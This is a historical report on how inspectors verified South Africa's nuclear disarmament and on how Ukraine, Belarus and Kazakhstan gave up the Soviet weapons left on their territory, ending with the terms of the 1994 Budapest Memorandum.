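Inspectors visited Vastrap, the old test site in the Kalahari, and found a corrugated metal building about twenty meters wide, with a large concrete ramp on the floor. Their hosts said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took environmental samples, which can reveal tiny traces of nuclear material, and reported no evidence of nuclear explosive tests. South Africa had in fact never carried out a test at the site, but the building stood over one of the test shafts.

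The other was Building 5000, which stood abandoned at the Pelindaba nuclear center. South African officials described it as a former "general purpose critical facility", meaning a place where physicists bring fissile material close to a chain reaction to measure how it behaves. They left out that it had served the bomb program. Baeckmann and colleagues write that officials readily gave access to such places while claiming not to know exactly what had gone on there.

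The 1992 finding about the uranium remained valid because the declared inventory already included the HEU from the bombs. But South Africa's willingness to give inspectors access was poor evidence that it was disclosing everything, since the IAEA had thanked it for its cooperation while the government was hiding that it had built six bombs.

### Checking bombs that no longer existed

After de Klerk's speech in March 1993, the inspectors also had to confirm that South Africa had destroyed every weapon it had built and returned all the HEU to civilian use. Teams of about twelve people made three main visits between April and August, according to Kelley's *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020).

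Most of the inspectors worked on the uranium accounts. Kelley was the only IAEA employee with clearance to study weapon designs, which the agency must not spread to countries without nuclear weapons. He could not share the details even with the agency, so he gave Blix a statement of his findings that left them out. The examination of the weapons program took about 30 person-days in the field, compared with hundreds for the uranium.

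On March 17, a week before his speech, de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the program's documents, reportedly some 12,000 of them. They finished on March 23, and the inspectors had to work from what was left. They matched Armscor's records of dismantled HEU parts against the civilian agency's accounts and concluded that all the HEU supplied for weapons had come back. They also compared serial numbers on surviving components with the logbooks for each bomb. Perricos and a Norwegian colleague who could make out the Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault cross-checking papers.

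Inspectors could not check everything. The IAEA reported in 1993 that South Africa had no records of how it had taken apart its experimental models or its first device, which was meant for an underground test. The staff also had not recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the program, because they had thought of it as ordinary metal.

The documents South Africa destroyed could have helped someone rebuild the bomb, so destroying them was not necessarily a cover-up. The IAEA team itself advised South Africa to keep the remaining archive for three months, in case of further questions, and then destroy it. Perricos remembered following trucks full of records into the desert, where the records were burned. In July 1993 inspectors also watched South Africa put the Vastrap test shafts out of use.

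South Africa had barred inspectors in advance from investigating foreign suppliers or asking about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs. It ruled out questions about suppliers because the answers might have exposed people to prosecution for breaking sanctions. Kelley considers both limits reasonable and says that they did not prevent a resolution. But in 1992 South Africa had already withheld the shipping papers for uranium it had imported outside safeguards, some of which had fed the Y Plant. Because the team couldn't investigate the suppliers, it couldn't check that part of the balance against the sellers' documents either.

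In September 1993 the IAEA told its members that the HEU declaration was consistent with what the Y Plant could have produced. Stumpf called the General Conference's response a "positive verdict", but in its resolution the conference only "takes note" of the report and asks South Africa to remain transparent. Baeckmann and colleagues saw no reason to think that the inventory was incomplete or that any of the weapons program survived, but acknowledged that some uncertainty always remains with a large nuclear program.

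The IAEA did not draw its broader conclusion about South Africa until 2010, partly because South Africa accepted the necessary additional protocol only in 2002. The other cause of delay was that inspectors had to estimate how much uranium was in thousands of drums of contaminated filters and scrap at Pelindaba. Work on some of the HEU waste went on until 2012. Kelley describes this as an accounting problem rather than a sign that anyone feared a new weapons program.

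### Iraq, where inspectors had to force their way in

Many of the same inspectors were working in Iraq, where the UN Security Council had given them the right to go anywhere after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's first declaration was a few paragraphs long and left out its entire secret program. Inspectors found tonnes of undeclared nuclear material. In September 1991 they raided offices for documents, then spent several days in a standoff in a parking lot because they refused to give the documents back. Kelley estimates that the nuclear inspections took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995, not counting a large support staff. In South Africa the inspectors rented cars and picked their own hotels. Yet even in Iraq the search was not exhaustive. Undeclared uranium compounds turned up in Mosul in 2014, after the IAEA had drawn its broader conclusion for the country.

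### What cooperation could not prove

South Africa's cooperation made the inspectors' work quick and cheap. Within six months they understood the weapons program and had a reasonably complete picture of the uranium. They could interview the engineers, visit sites that were not on any list and ask for an explanation when the numbers looked wrong. Stumpf describes the government's invitation as "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason".

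That openness did not cover everything. Heinonen (2016), in *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*, points out that South Africa also had chemical and biological weapons programs, and that their dismantlement was not internationally verified. The reason to believe South Africa about its bombs is therefore mainly the uranium. The Y Plant was its only source of HEU, and the inspectors had a fair idea of how much the plant could have made. They had no comparable way to count drawings, or to find out what people remembered or had passed on.

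Kelley draws six lessons from South Africa, Iraq and Libya. The one that best fits South Africa is that evidence should not be destroyed before inspectors have analyzed it. He writes that the inspectors had to rely on "circumstantial secondary data" because the bombs were already gone. He also warns inspectors not to give up rights, since they are hard to win back. Inspectors started with few rights in South Africa because the weapons visits were voluntary and the host could set conditions.

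He calls for inspectors with wider industrial experience because of cases like a North Korean tunnel complex, where American nuclear specialists could tell that it wasn't a reactor but couldn't tell what it was. The 1992 visit to the shed at Vastrap had a similar result. He also concludes that some governments may refuse to accept that disarmament has succeeded. The United States invaded Iraq even though inspectors had found no revived nuclear program there in 2002 and 2003.

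The last two lessons are that inspectors must protect secrets and must not abuse their access. UN missile inspectors in Iraq had damaged their organization's reputation by letting some colleagues plant sensors unrelated to their mandate. In South Africa the IAEA kept its findings from member governments, though some ambassadors tried to get them from inspectors over expensive dinners. This protected the agency's independence, but it also meant that no other copy of the detailed records existed, and the IAEA then lost its files. Kelley reports that some turned up in 2008 and that a clerk destroyed them the following year. The files from Iraq, which the inspectors had shared with the UN in New York, survive.

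## What did Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherit, and could they have used it?

South Africa could have used its bombs whenever its government chose, but it was much less clear whether Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan could use the weapons left on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) puts the Soviet total at about 29,000 weapons, of which Russia inherited more than two-thirds.

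Strategic weapons were the main worry because they could reach the United States. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) takes its title from a CIA list of the strategic warheads outside Russia. The figures below come mostly from Budjeryn and from *The Trilateral Process* (2011), a history by Pifer, a former US ambassador to Ukraine. Ranges show where accounts differ.

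| | Ukraine | Kazakhstan | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | 130 SS-19s and 46 SS-24s, in silos | 104 SS-18s, in silos | 81 SS-25s, on mobile launchers |
| Warheads on those missiles | 1,240 | 1,040 | 81 |
| Strategic bombers | 44 | 40 | None |
| Nuclear cruise missiles for the bombers | About 600 to 1,070 | 320 to 370 | None |
| Strategic warheads in all | About 1,900 | About 1,400 | 81 |
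| Tactical (shorter-range) weapons | 2,500 to 2,900 | Number never disclosed | More than 100 |

Ukraine had more strategic warheads than Britain, France and China combined, so people often say it gave up the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. It also had the design bureau and factory in Dnipropetrovsk that produced the SS-18 and SS-24 missiles. Kazakhstan had uranium mines, a nuclear fuel plant and the Semipalatinsk test range. None of the three countries had a warhead factory.

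### Who could fire the missiles

The Soviet army sent orders straight from Moscow to the rocket units, bypassing the republics' governments. In the 2022 Arms Control Today interview *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, Budjeryn says those governments didn't know everything that was on their territory. When US Secretary of State James Baker first came to discuss the weapons, Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, and his foreign minister could only take notes and put the questions to their scientists and generals afterwards.

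On December 25, 1991, the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, handed the launch codes to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. Five days later the former republics agreed that Yeltsin would need the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to use nuclear weapons. A special telephone line was to connect the four men. But the agreement gave the other three leaders no physical means of stopping a launch. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, told the French foreign minister in January 1992 that Yeltsin had signed a secret decree allowing him to skip the consultation in an emergency.

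In April 1992 Ukraine declared "administrative control" of the strategic forces on its soil, though it did not yet control the launch codes. Rocket troops who wanted to stay swore loyalty to Ukraine. The Ukrainian military then looked after the missiles day to day, but launch orders still came from Moscow. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's official history, quoted by the Cato Institute, says the rocket army's underground command centers in Ukraine held preplanned launch codes, but that nobody disputed Moscow's authority to launch.

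Kravchuk wanted a veto over missile launches from Ukraine because he worried that Russia might fire from there and Ukrainians would suffer the retaliation. Pifer reports statements from both capitals that a launch required orders from Russian headquarters and from the Ukrainian president. However, the veto seems to have depended on one officer's loyalty. According to *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017), by September 1992 Kravchuk had arranged to exchange codes with the general commanding the rocket army in Ukraine, but apparently no device would have blocked a launch if the general had obeyed Moscow without calling him. The head of Khartron, a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems, had already told the government that it could not add a "blocking button" without Russia's consent.

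Russia did not fully trust the arrangement either. According to a US cable in the National Security Archive's collection, Yeltsin told Baker in January 1992 that Russia was considering secretly disabling the missiles in the other three countries by swapping a minor component during routine maintenance.

### Could Ukraine have taken control?

Ukraine could not have launched the missiles on its own at the end of 1991. Popular accounts on both sides tend to confuse this with whether it could have learned to. Sinovets and Budjeryn cite estimates from the time that Ukraine would have needed six to 18 months to gain launch control. TIME reported a Russian calculation that deciphering the codes would take six months to a year.

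The estimates are plausible because Ukrainian companies had built parts of the Soviet system. Khartron had made guidance systems for the SS-18, and Monolit had made command hardware for Soviet missiles, including the devices that blocked unauthorized access. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command systems, thought the easiest route was to rebuild the guidance and blocking devices of the SS-24s. The bombers had even weaker protection. Their cruise missiles had coded locks, but Blair called these "just gimmicks designed to buy time", and the Ukrainian air force reportedly had custody of both the aircraft and the missiles.

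*Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* (Bogden, 2023), which draws on newly released archives, argues that Ukraine's supposed incapacity is a myth that excuses American pressure on it to disarm. Bogden's main technical evidence is a memo that James Woolsey, later director of the CIA, wrote during the 1992 US election campaign. Woolsey concluded that Ukraine, unlike Belarus and Kazakhstan, had a military industry "capable of supporting a nuclear-armed state". This is a judgment about industry in general, and in the parts Bogden quotes, Woolsey gives no timetable or cost and doesn't discuss the codes.

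Bogden also quotes Eduard Shevardnadze, the former Soviet foreign minister, who told Kravchuk in 1993 that even one missile would keep Ukraine independent. Shevardnadze knew the Kremlin well, but his opinion about how Russian leaders would react to a Ukrainian missile doesn't help establish whether Ukraine could have operated one.

Budjeryn is close to this view on the technical question, though she is often cited against it. She and Sinovets concluded that Ukraine had a much greater capacity to develop a deterrent than people usually assume. *Dr. Mariana Budjeryn on the Collapse of the USSR*, NTI's summary of a seminar she gave, concludes that Ukraine gave up "at most, a nuclear option" rather than a working deterrent. She disagrees with Bogden mostly about what it would have cost to turn that option into a deterrent, and whether the result would have been much use.

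### Range, spare parts and money

The Soviet Union had built these missiles to hit the United States, and they were poorly suited to deterring a neighbor. The SS-24's minimum range was 2,700 km, so from Ukraine it could not hit targets in European Russia. Budjeryn makes the same point in her interview when she asks whether Ukraine could credibly have threatened Vladivostok, on Russia's Pacific coast. Her paper with Sinovets shows that this argument does not apply to the whole arsenal. The bombers had no minimum range, and Soviet engineers had tested the SS-19 at ranges of about 1,000 km, roughly the distance to Moscow from Khmelnytskyi, where 90 of them were based.

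The SS-19s had other problems. They used a highly toxic, corrosive liquid fuel, were not built in Ukraine, and were due to reach the end of their service life in 1998. Ukrainians who wanted to keep some missiles asked for the SS-24s, which were newer and made in Ukraine. That choice is hard to reconcile with a serious plan to deter Russia.

Warheads were a bigger difficulty because they deteriorate. Shortly after independence, senior rocket officers spent a day reviewing with foreign and defense ministry officials what a Ukrainian nuclear force would need. According to Pifer's account of the meeting, the warheads would last no more than 10 to 15 years. Many use tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion. Tritium decays, so someone has to keep producing it. Ukraine also had no test site and no Soviet test data to check whether aging warheads still worked. The officials expected the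 cost to reach billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions.

Vitaly Kataev, a Russian defense-industry official, suggested in 1994 that Russia should stop asking for the warheads. He thought that they were good for 12 years and that Ukraine would soon be paying Russia to take them away. He had an obvious interest in making Ukraine's bargaining position look weak, though his figure fits the one the Ukrainian officers had used.

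Replacing the warheads would have required plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and a factory to turn the material into weapons. In mid-1993 Ukraine's space agency studied what it would take to build a centrifuge plant, a warhead factory, and a control and guidance system for the SS-24s. Its former director told Budjeryn that the agency found that all three were feasible and would cost about $3 billion. The foreign ministry estimated that reprocessing material from expired warheads would cost $400–500 million a year. Ukraine's economy was shrinking fast, and the country depended on Russia to fuel the nuclear power stations that supplied about 30% of its energy.

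Ukraine could most likely have taken control of some weapons within a year or two, probably starting with those for the bombers. It could not have kept them working much beyond the end of the 1990s without building most of a nuclear weapons industry. Poorer countries have built such industries, and Sinovets and Budjeryn point out that Ukraine started with far more than India, Pakistan or North Korea had.

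### Why Ukraine did not try

In July 1990, while still a Soviet republic, Ukraine had declared its intention not to accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. One reason was that the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl power plant had turned many Ukrainians against everything nuclear. Another, according to the diplomat who wrote the clause, was that Soviet nuclear forces tied Ukraine to Moscow, so the country could not be fully independent while it kept them.

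Relations with Russia soured within weeks of independence, over Crimea and the Soviet fleet based there, and the Ukrainian government began to claim that it owned the warheads. Russia and the United States suspected that Ukraine wanted a deterrent. In the records and interviews that Sinovets and Budjeryn collected, hardly anyone in Ukrainian politics argued for one. The exception was Volodymyr Tolubko, a former missile commander, who wanted to run the force jointly with Russia. For Kravchuk, ownership meant a right to compensation and security guarantees. Anatoliy Lopata, a former chief of the general staff, said that nobody had asked his staff to plan for taking control of the weapons.

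Some of this evidence comes from politicians and generals who said, more than 20 years later, that they had acted responsibly, and many of the relevant files are still secret. The CIA and the Russian military reportedly detected Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the control system in 1993. Sinovets and Budjeryn could not confirm those reports, which Russia may have spread to cause alarm. But if Ukraine had seriously tried to build a deterrent, there would probably be more evidence of it than a feasibility study.

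A Ukrainian government paper in the National Security Archive also warned that a weapons program would bring growing pressure and sanctions like those North Korea, India and Pakistan faced.

### The tactical weapons leave first

The Soviet military had begun quietly pulling tactical nuclear weapons out of the outer republics in the late 1980s. These weapons were small, numerous and scattered, which made them easier to steal or lose than a missile in a silo. In September 1991, US President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American tactical weapons to central storage and destroy many of them. Gorbachev promised similar steps a week later, which gave Moscow an acceptable reason to speed up its withdrawals. In December, Ukraine agreed that all the tactical weapons on its territory would be removed by July 1, 1992.

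Kravchuk halted the shipments in February 1992 because he had no proof that Russia was dismantling the weapons, and he announced the halt in March. Shipments resumed in April after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling. When Kravchuk visited Washington in early May, a reporter asked him about claims from Moscow that every tactical weapon had already left. He answered that about half had gone, but the next day he said that all of them had, except those belonging to the disputed Black Sea Fleet. Pifer suggests that either the defense ministry had not told the president or the Russians had taken the weapons away without telling the Ukrainians. If the Russians did, Ukraine had less control over the nuclear weapons it inherited than its claims of ownership implied.

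### The Lisbon Protocol

The strategic weapons came with a legal problem. In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, a treaty limiting each to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 strategic warheads. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, leaving its strategic weapons in four countries.

American officials offered those countries two ways to fix this. The United States could sign an agreement with Russia alone and leave Russia to deal with the other three, or all five could sign together. Russia preferred the first. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan insisted on the second because it would treat them as successors to the Soviet Union rather than as places where Russia kept missiles. Baker wanted a quick settlement that left only one nuclear state. Some in the Bush administration had thought a Ukrainian arsenal could be a useful check on Russia, but according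 to Pifer none of them chose to challenge Baker.

The United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the Lisbon Protocol on May 23, 1992. Under it, the four former Soviet states became parties to START I and took over the Soviet obligations. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". In an accompanying letter, Ukrainian President Leonid Kravchuk promised to eliminate every nuclear weapon in Ukraine within seven years.

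The protocol gave each side something it badly wanted. It made the three countries full parties to a treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, but it also committed them to being non-nuclear. Ukraine used that ambiguity to keep bargaining until late 1994, when it joined the NPT in return for compensation and security assurances.

### American money

None of the new states could afford to dismantle the missiles. In November 1991 Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to pay for securing and destroying Soviet weapons out of the US defense budget, starting at $400 million a year. Supporters worried more that unpaid soldiers and scientists would sell what they were guarding than that Ukraine or Kazakhstan would attack anyone. In December 1991 the US defense secretary, Dick Cheney, said that as many as 250 weapons could go missing even if the Soviets kept control of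 99% of their stockpile, but according to the National Security Archive, none did.

The program paid for work such as cutting up missiles and blowing up silos. In Ukraine that took ten years and cost the United States $630 million, according to a talk at the Wilson Center by Joseph Harahan, the program's official historian. Pifer considers the money important to the agreement too, because Ukraine wanted to know, among other things, who would pay before it would give up anything. With American help, Russia moved more than 3,300 warheads out of the three countries, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service.

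### Why Belarus and Kazakhstan settled sooner

Like Ukraine, Belarus had set out to become a nuclear-free state, and Budjeryn writes that it "did not need to be coerced at all". According to a review of her book *Inheriting the Bomb* in The Strategy Bridge, Belarus's parliament was united and shared Russia's view of how to proceed. Belarus joined the NPT in 1993. Its missiles were mobile, so there were no silos of liquid-fueled rockets to empty. Alexander Lukashenko, who became president in 1994, hinted that he might keep the remaining missiles, but Pifer says no one in Russia or the West took this as a serious risk. The last missiles left in 1996.

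Kazakhstan hesitated longer. It had made no anti-nuclear declaration before independence, and in early 1992 Nazarbayev followed Ukraine's line closely enough that Russian officials thought he might try to keep some weapons. Kazakhstan also made the unusual legal argument that it deserved at least temporary nuclear status because the Soviet Union had been exploding nuclear devices on its territory since 1949, before the NPT's 1967 cutoff.

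Soviet testing also made nuclear weapons unpopular in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union carried out at least 460 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. A mass movement opposed the testing, and Nazarbayev closed the site in August 1991, before Kazakhstan became independent. He would have struggled to persuade the public that the weapons were a national asset.

The legal claim seems to have been mainly a way to get better terms. According to the Strategy Bridge review, Kazakhstan pressed it to secure financial help from abroad. Recognition mattered too, since the United States had made clear that diplomatic relations depended on a promise to disarm. Bourdais Park and Chung describe all three countries as "trading states", which exchanged weapons for firmer sovereignty. The description fits Kazakhstan well but Belarus less well, because Belarus hardly bargained.

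By May 1992 Nazarbayev had returned to the non-nuclear position, and no one in parliament could stop him. START I also helped, because it required the Soviet side to eliminate half of its 308 SS-18 silos. The 104 in Kazakhstan made up two-thirds of that cut, so Russia could meet most of its obligation without eliminating silos on its own territory. Kazakhstan joined the NPT in February 1994, and its last warheads left in spring 1995.

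Ukraine had a stronger bargaining position than Belarus or Kazakhstan and more disputes with Russia, and nationalists in its parliament could delay an agreement.

### Project Sapphire

The warhead agreements did not cover the 600 kg of HEU that the United States removed in Project Sapphire. It was at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, left over from making fuel for Soviet submarines. Kazakhstan's government told the United States about the uranium and agreed to its removal. In the autumn of 1994, an American team secretly packed it and flew it to Tennessee. The operation used money from the Nunn-Lugar program.

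This uranium was arguably more usable than the 1,400 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Kazakhstan Special Weapons* reports that Russian rocket forces kept operational control of the missiles throughout. The uranium had no codes, though anyone who got hold of it would still have had to design and build a bomb. They would have skipped the hardest step, which is producing the material.

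### The three countries since

Of the three states, Kazakhstan has had the least trouble keeping to its decision to give up nuclear weapons. According to NTI's *Kazakhstan*, it now mines 43% of the world's uranium and hosts an IAEA reserve of low-enriched fuel. It has no enrichment plant of its own that could make weapons material.

Ukraine has remained a non-nuclear member of the NPT, even though Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Some members of parliament proposed leaving the treaty in 2014, and in a poll that year 49.3% of Ukrainians favored becoming a nuclear state again, up from a previous high of 33% in 1994.

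Belarus has moved the furthest from its non-nuclear pledge. Its constitution had committed it to becoming a nuclear-free zone, but a referendum removed that commitment in February 2022, days after Russian troops attacked Ukraine from Belarusian soil. Russian nuclear-capable Iskander missile systems have been in the country since June 2023, according to Grey Dynamics' *Russian Nuclear Weapons in Belarus*. In December 2025 Russia's top general confirmed that Russia had formed a brigade there with the Oreshnik, a longer-range missile that can also carry nuclear warheads. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, by Duitsman, Eveleth and Lewis, uses satellite images to locate the brigade's likely base at a former airfield five kilometers from the Russian border. In May 2026 the two countries practiced moving and deploying nuclear weapons from unplanned launch sites, according to The Moscow Times'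 *Russia and Belarus Launch Joint Nuclear Drills* (2026).

It is less certain that there are any warheads in Belarus, though Lukashenko says there are. Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, saw no evidence of them and thought they were probably still in storage in Russia, according to Pozirk's *UN researcher doubts presence of Russian nukes in Belarus*. A Ukrainian intelligence chief told Euromaidan Press that the launchers had arrived but the warheads had not. Western officials have confirmed a deployment but have not made clear whether they meant launchers or warheads. A storage site for warheads appeared to be nearing completion in May 2026, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), so the answer may change soon.

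Even if the warheads arrive, Belarus will host them without possessing them. The NPT forbids a non-nuclear member to receive nuclear weapons or control over them. Russia says it keeps control, and on that basis the deployment does not formally break the treaty. The United States makes the same argument about the bombs it stores in several NATO countries. Lukashenko often talks as though the weapons were partly his, but Russia owns them and only Russia can authorize their use. Belarus was in the same position in early 1992, but this time its government asked for the weapons.

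## What did Ukraine receive for its warheads, and was the trade a mistake?

Ukraine declared in 1990 that it would have no nuclear weapons, and in the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992 it promised the United States and Russia the same. From then on it argued mainly about the terms. Pifer, who worked on the deal as an American diplomat, writes that the Ukrainian government wanted four questions answered before it gave up the warheads: what would protect the country afterwards; how Ukraine would get the value of the uranium in the warheads, which could be used as fuel in power stations; who would pay to destroy the missiles and their silos; and where and under what conditions the destruction would take place.

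Settling these questions took two and a half years. Ukraine did fairly well on money and procedure, but it received promises of much less protection than it had asked for, and Russia later broke even those.

### Claiming the warheads

Ukraine's main bargaining position was that it owned the warheads. In December 1992 its foreign ministry circulated a memorandum claiming the right to own all their components. Russia rejected this claim outright. The NPT has no category for a state that owns nuclear weapons temporarily, so Russian diplomats argued that an owner could not join as a non-nuclear member. American officials tried to stay out of the argument but agreed that Ukraine had a right to the commercial value of the uranium. That made a deal possible, because Ukraine could be paid for the uranium without anyone accepting that it owned the warheads.

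Protection was harder to negotiate because James Baker, the US secretary of state, at first resisted making any security promises. He expected other former Soviet states to ask for the same. James Timbie, a State Department adviser, suggested offering a promise that Ukraine would get automatically when it joined the NPT. The United States had already promised not to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's non-nuclear members, except those that attacked it or its allies alongside a nuclear state. Timbie later suggested adding promises from the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 declaration in which the United States, the Soviet Union and most of Europe agreed to respect one another's borders. Baker accepted both ideas because neither committed the United States to anything new.

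Budjeryn (2018), in *Security for Disarmament*, introduces Ukrainian documents showing that the country's diplomats tried hard to get a new, legally binding commitment from the United States but failed. In July 1993 Borys Tarasyuk, the deputy foreign minister, proposed a treaty on security guarantees, which the Americans strongly resisted, according to Pifer. A treaty would have needed the Senate's approval, which neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted to seek.

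Meanwhile, Ukraine's parliament was becoming more assertive. In April 1993, 162 of its 450 members signed a statement calling Ukraine a "nuclear state". In early July, the parliament voted 226 to 15 for a foreign policy doctrine that claimed ownership of the weapons but promised not to use them. The Russian parliament then voted unanimously that Sevastopol, the Crimean port where the Black Sea Fleet was based, belonged to Russia. Boris Yeltsin's government distanced itself from the vote, and the UN Security Council reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity, but the vote gave Ukrainians good reason to want more than verbal assurances.

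In September, Yeltsin and the Ukrainian president, Leonid Kravchuk, met at Massandra in Crimea and announced that they had settled nearly everything. Russia would take Ukraine's share of the fleet and write off $2.5 billion of energy debt, and all the warheads would leave within two years of ratification by Ukraine's parliament. The deal fell apart almost at once. Critics in Ukraine accused Kravchuk of giving up too much for too little. One of his advisers reportedly deleted the word "all" from the agreement on transferring the weapons, and the two sides still dispute whether he did so before or after they finished the text.

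The failure at Massandra persuaded the United States to join the negotiations directly. That autumn, Ukrainian officials shocked the Americans by telling them that all the guards at the warhead storage sites were Ukrainian. The Americans had assumed that Russian soldiers guarded the warheads, with Ukrainians forming only an outer ring. The Russians confirmed the Ukrainian account and did not seem very worried, perhaps because they had removed the firing devices.

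### Parliament names its terms

On November 18, 1993, Ukraine's parliament ratified START I, the treaty on cutting strategic weapons, but attached conditions that undid much of it. Parliament said Ukraine had to eliminate only 36% of the launchers and 42% of the warheads, and it rejected the promise to join the NPT "in the shortest possible time". It again claimed ownership of the weapons, made disarmament depend on security guarantees and financial help, and demanded payment for the uranium in the tactical weapons that had gone to Russia in 1992.

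Washington and Moscow refused to accept this as ratification, and Clinton telephoned Kravchuk to complain. A former Ukrainian diplomat later said that parliament had in effect listed what Ukraine needed to finish the deal. The government and parliament may have agreed to play good cop and bad cop. Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025) debate Budjeryn's book on the subject in *The Disintegration of the USSR*, where Pifer recalls that he asked a former senior Ukrainian official about this in 2019 and that the official "deftly avoided" answering.

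Whether or not it was deliberate, the pressure partly worked. Ukraine was compensated for the tactical weapons even though they had already left, but it did not get the binding guarantee.

### The Trilateral Statement

Ukrainian, Russian and American negotiators met in Washington on January 3 and 4, 1994. By the end of the second day, only two problems remained, both about what the governments could admit in public. Ukraine was willing to send away every warhead by June 1, 1996, but did not want its parliament to know, because START I allowed seven years to do so. Russia was willing to cancel some Ukrainian energy debt in payment for the tactical weapons, but feared that other former Soviet republics would then ask for the same.

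The Americans suggested putting both promises in private letters between the presidents. That solved the problem, but it meant the Ukrainian government had agreed to a deadline it was hiding from its parliament.

The public part of the deal tied each side's deliveries to the other's. Within ten months Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, and Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Later shipments of warheads and fuel would also run in parallel, so neither country had to deliver everything first. Russia's atomic energy ministry lacked the cash to start making the fuel, so the United States advanced it $60 million against later payments for Russian uranium.

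On his way to Moscow to sign, Clinton stopped in Kyiv on January 12 and found Kravchuk having second thoughts. It is unclear how hard Clinton pressed him. Strobe Talbott, Clinton's chief adviser on the region, later wrote that the Americans had warned Kravchuk "in the bluntest of terms" and left him visibly shaken. The National Security Archive (2024) compared Talbott's account with the official transcript, which shows a much politer conversation, and found that Talbott was not listed as present. Pifer's version is closer to Talbott's, and Clinton may have said more in private than the note-taker recorded.

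Near the end of the conversation, Kravchuk said that Russia's president, Yeltsin, understood Ukraine's position, "but there is no eternal president and we worry about expansion." Two days later, Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement with Clinton and Yeltsin.

### From Moscow to Budapest

Ukrainian and Russian officials quickly settled the details, agreeing in February on monthly schedules and on a debt write-off of $400 million to $520 million for the tactical weapons. Russia also agreed to let Ukrainian experts watch it dismantle the strategic warheads, which the Russian military regarded as almost unprecedented. The same month, Ukraine's parliament ratified START I again, by 260 votes to 3, this time without the conditions. The first 60 warheads left in March, and fuel began to arrive in April.

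Ukraine still had not joined the NPT, and in July Kravchuk lost the presidency to Leonid Kuchma. Kuchma had run the rocket factory in Dnipropetrovsk, so he probably knew what keeping the missiles would involve. He urged parliament to join the treaty, and on November 16 it voted 301 to 8 to do so. But its resolution described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons, and Russia would not accept that.

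Nobody expected parliament to vote again, so the Americans proposed that Kuchma hand over the resolution with a diplomatic note saying Ukraine was joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state. Negotiators finished the note's wording only hours before the ceremony in Budapest on December 5, 1994. Kuchma delivered the documents there, and he, Clinton, Yeltsin and the British prime minister, John Major, signed the Budapest Memorandum. China and France separately gave Ukraine similar assurances.

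Budjeryn recalls in EPIK's *Promises undelivered* (2026) that the signing attracted little attention outside Ukraine. The headline from Budapest was Yeltsin's public outburst against the expansion of NATO, the American-led military alliance.

| What Ukraine wanted | What it got |
|---|---|
| A legally binding security guarantee | Political assurances, most of them restating earlier promises, and an agreement to consult |
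| Payment for the uranium in its strategic warheads | Fuel for its nuclear power stations |
| Payment for the uranium in the tactical weapons | $400 million to $520 million off its energy debt to Russia |
| Money for dismantling missiles, bombers and silos | At least $175 million from the United States, which had set aside almost $400 million by April 1996 |
| A say in how Russia disposed of the warheads | Ukrainian monitors at the dismantling |
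| Recognition as owner of the weapons | Recognition only as a Soviet successor under START I |
| Recognition of its borders | A written promise from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect them |

Ukraine received nearly all the material benefits. The figure of almost $400 million comes from a White House fact sheet that accompanies the US Department of State's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994). According to the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024), the fuel helped supply Ukraine's electricity for the next decade. That was a good return on aging warheads. The two governments had one more dispute over the debt write-off in May 1996, but they resolved it, and the last warheads left on time.

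The promise about borders also had some value, because Russian politicians were openly claiming Sevastopol and their president had now signed a promise to respect Ukrainian borders that included all of Crimea.

### The six paragraphs

The Budapest Memorandum is short. In its first five paragraphs the United States, Russia and Britain made promises to Ukraine, and in the sixth all four countries made a promise to one another. In plain words:

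1. They will respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders.
2. They will not threaten or use force against its territory or political independence, and will never use their weapons against it except in self-defense or as the UN Charter otherwise allows.
3. They will not use economic pressure to make Ukraine give up its sovereign rights to their advantage.
4. If Ukraine suffers aggression in which nuclear weapons are used, or a threat of it, they will immediately ask the UN Security Council to help.
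5. They will not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacks them, their forces or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state.
6. All four will consult if a question arises about these commitments.

The first three come mostly from the Helsinki Final Act. The next two repeat what the nuclear powers had already promised non-nuclear members of the NPT. The sixth was a late addition, and Pifer writes that it was very important to Ukraine.

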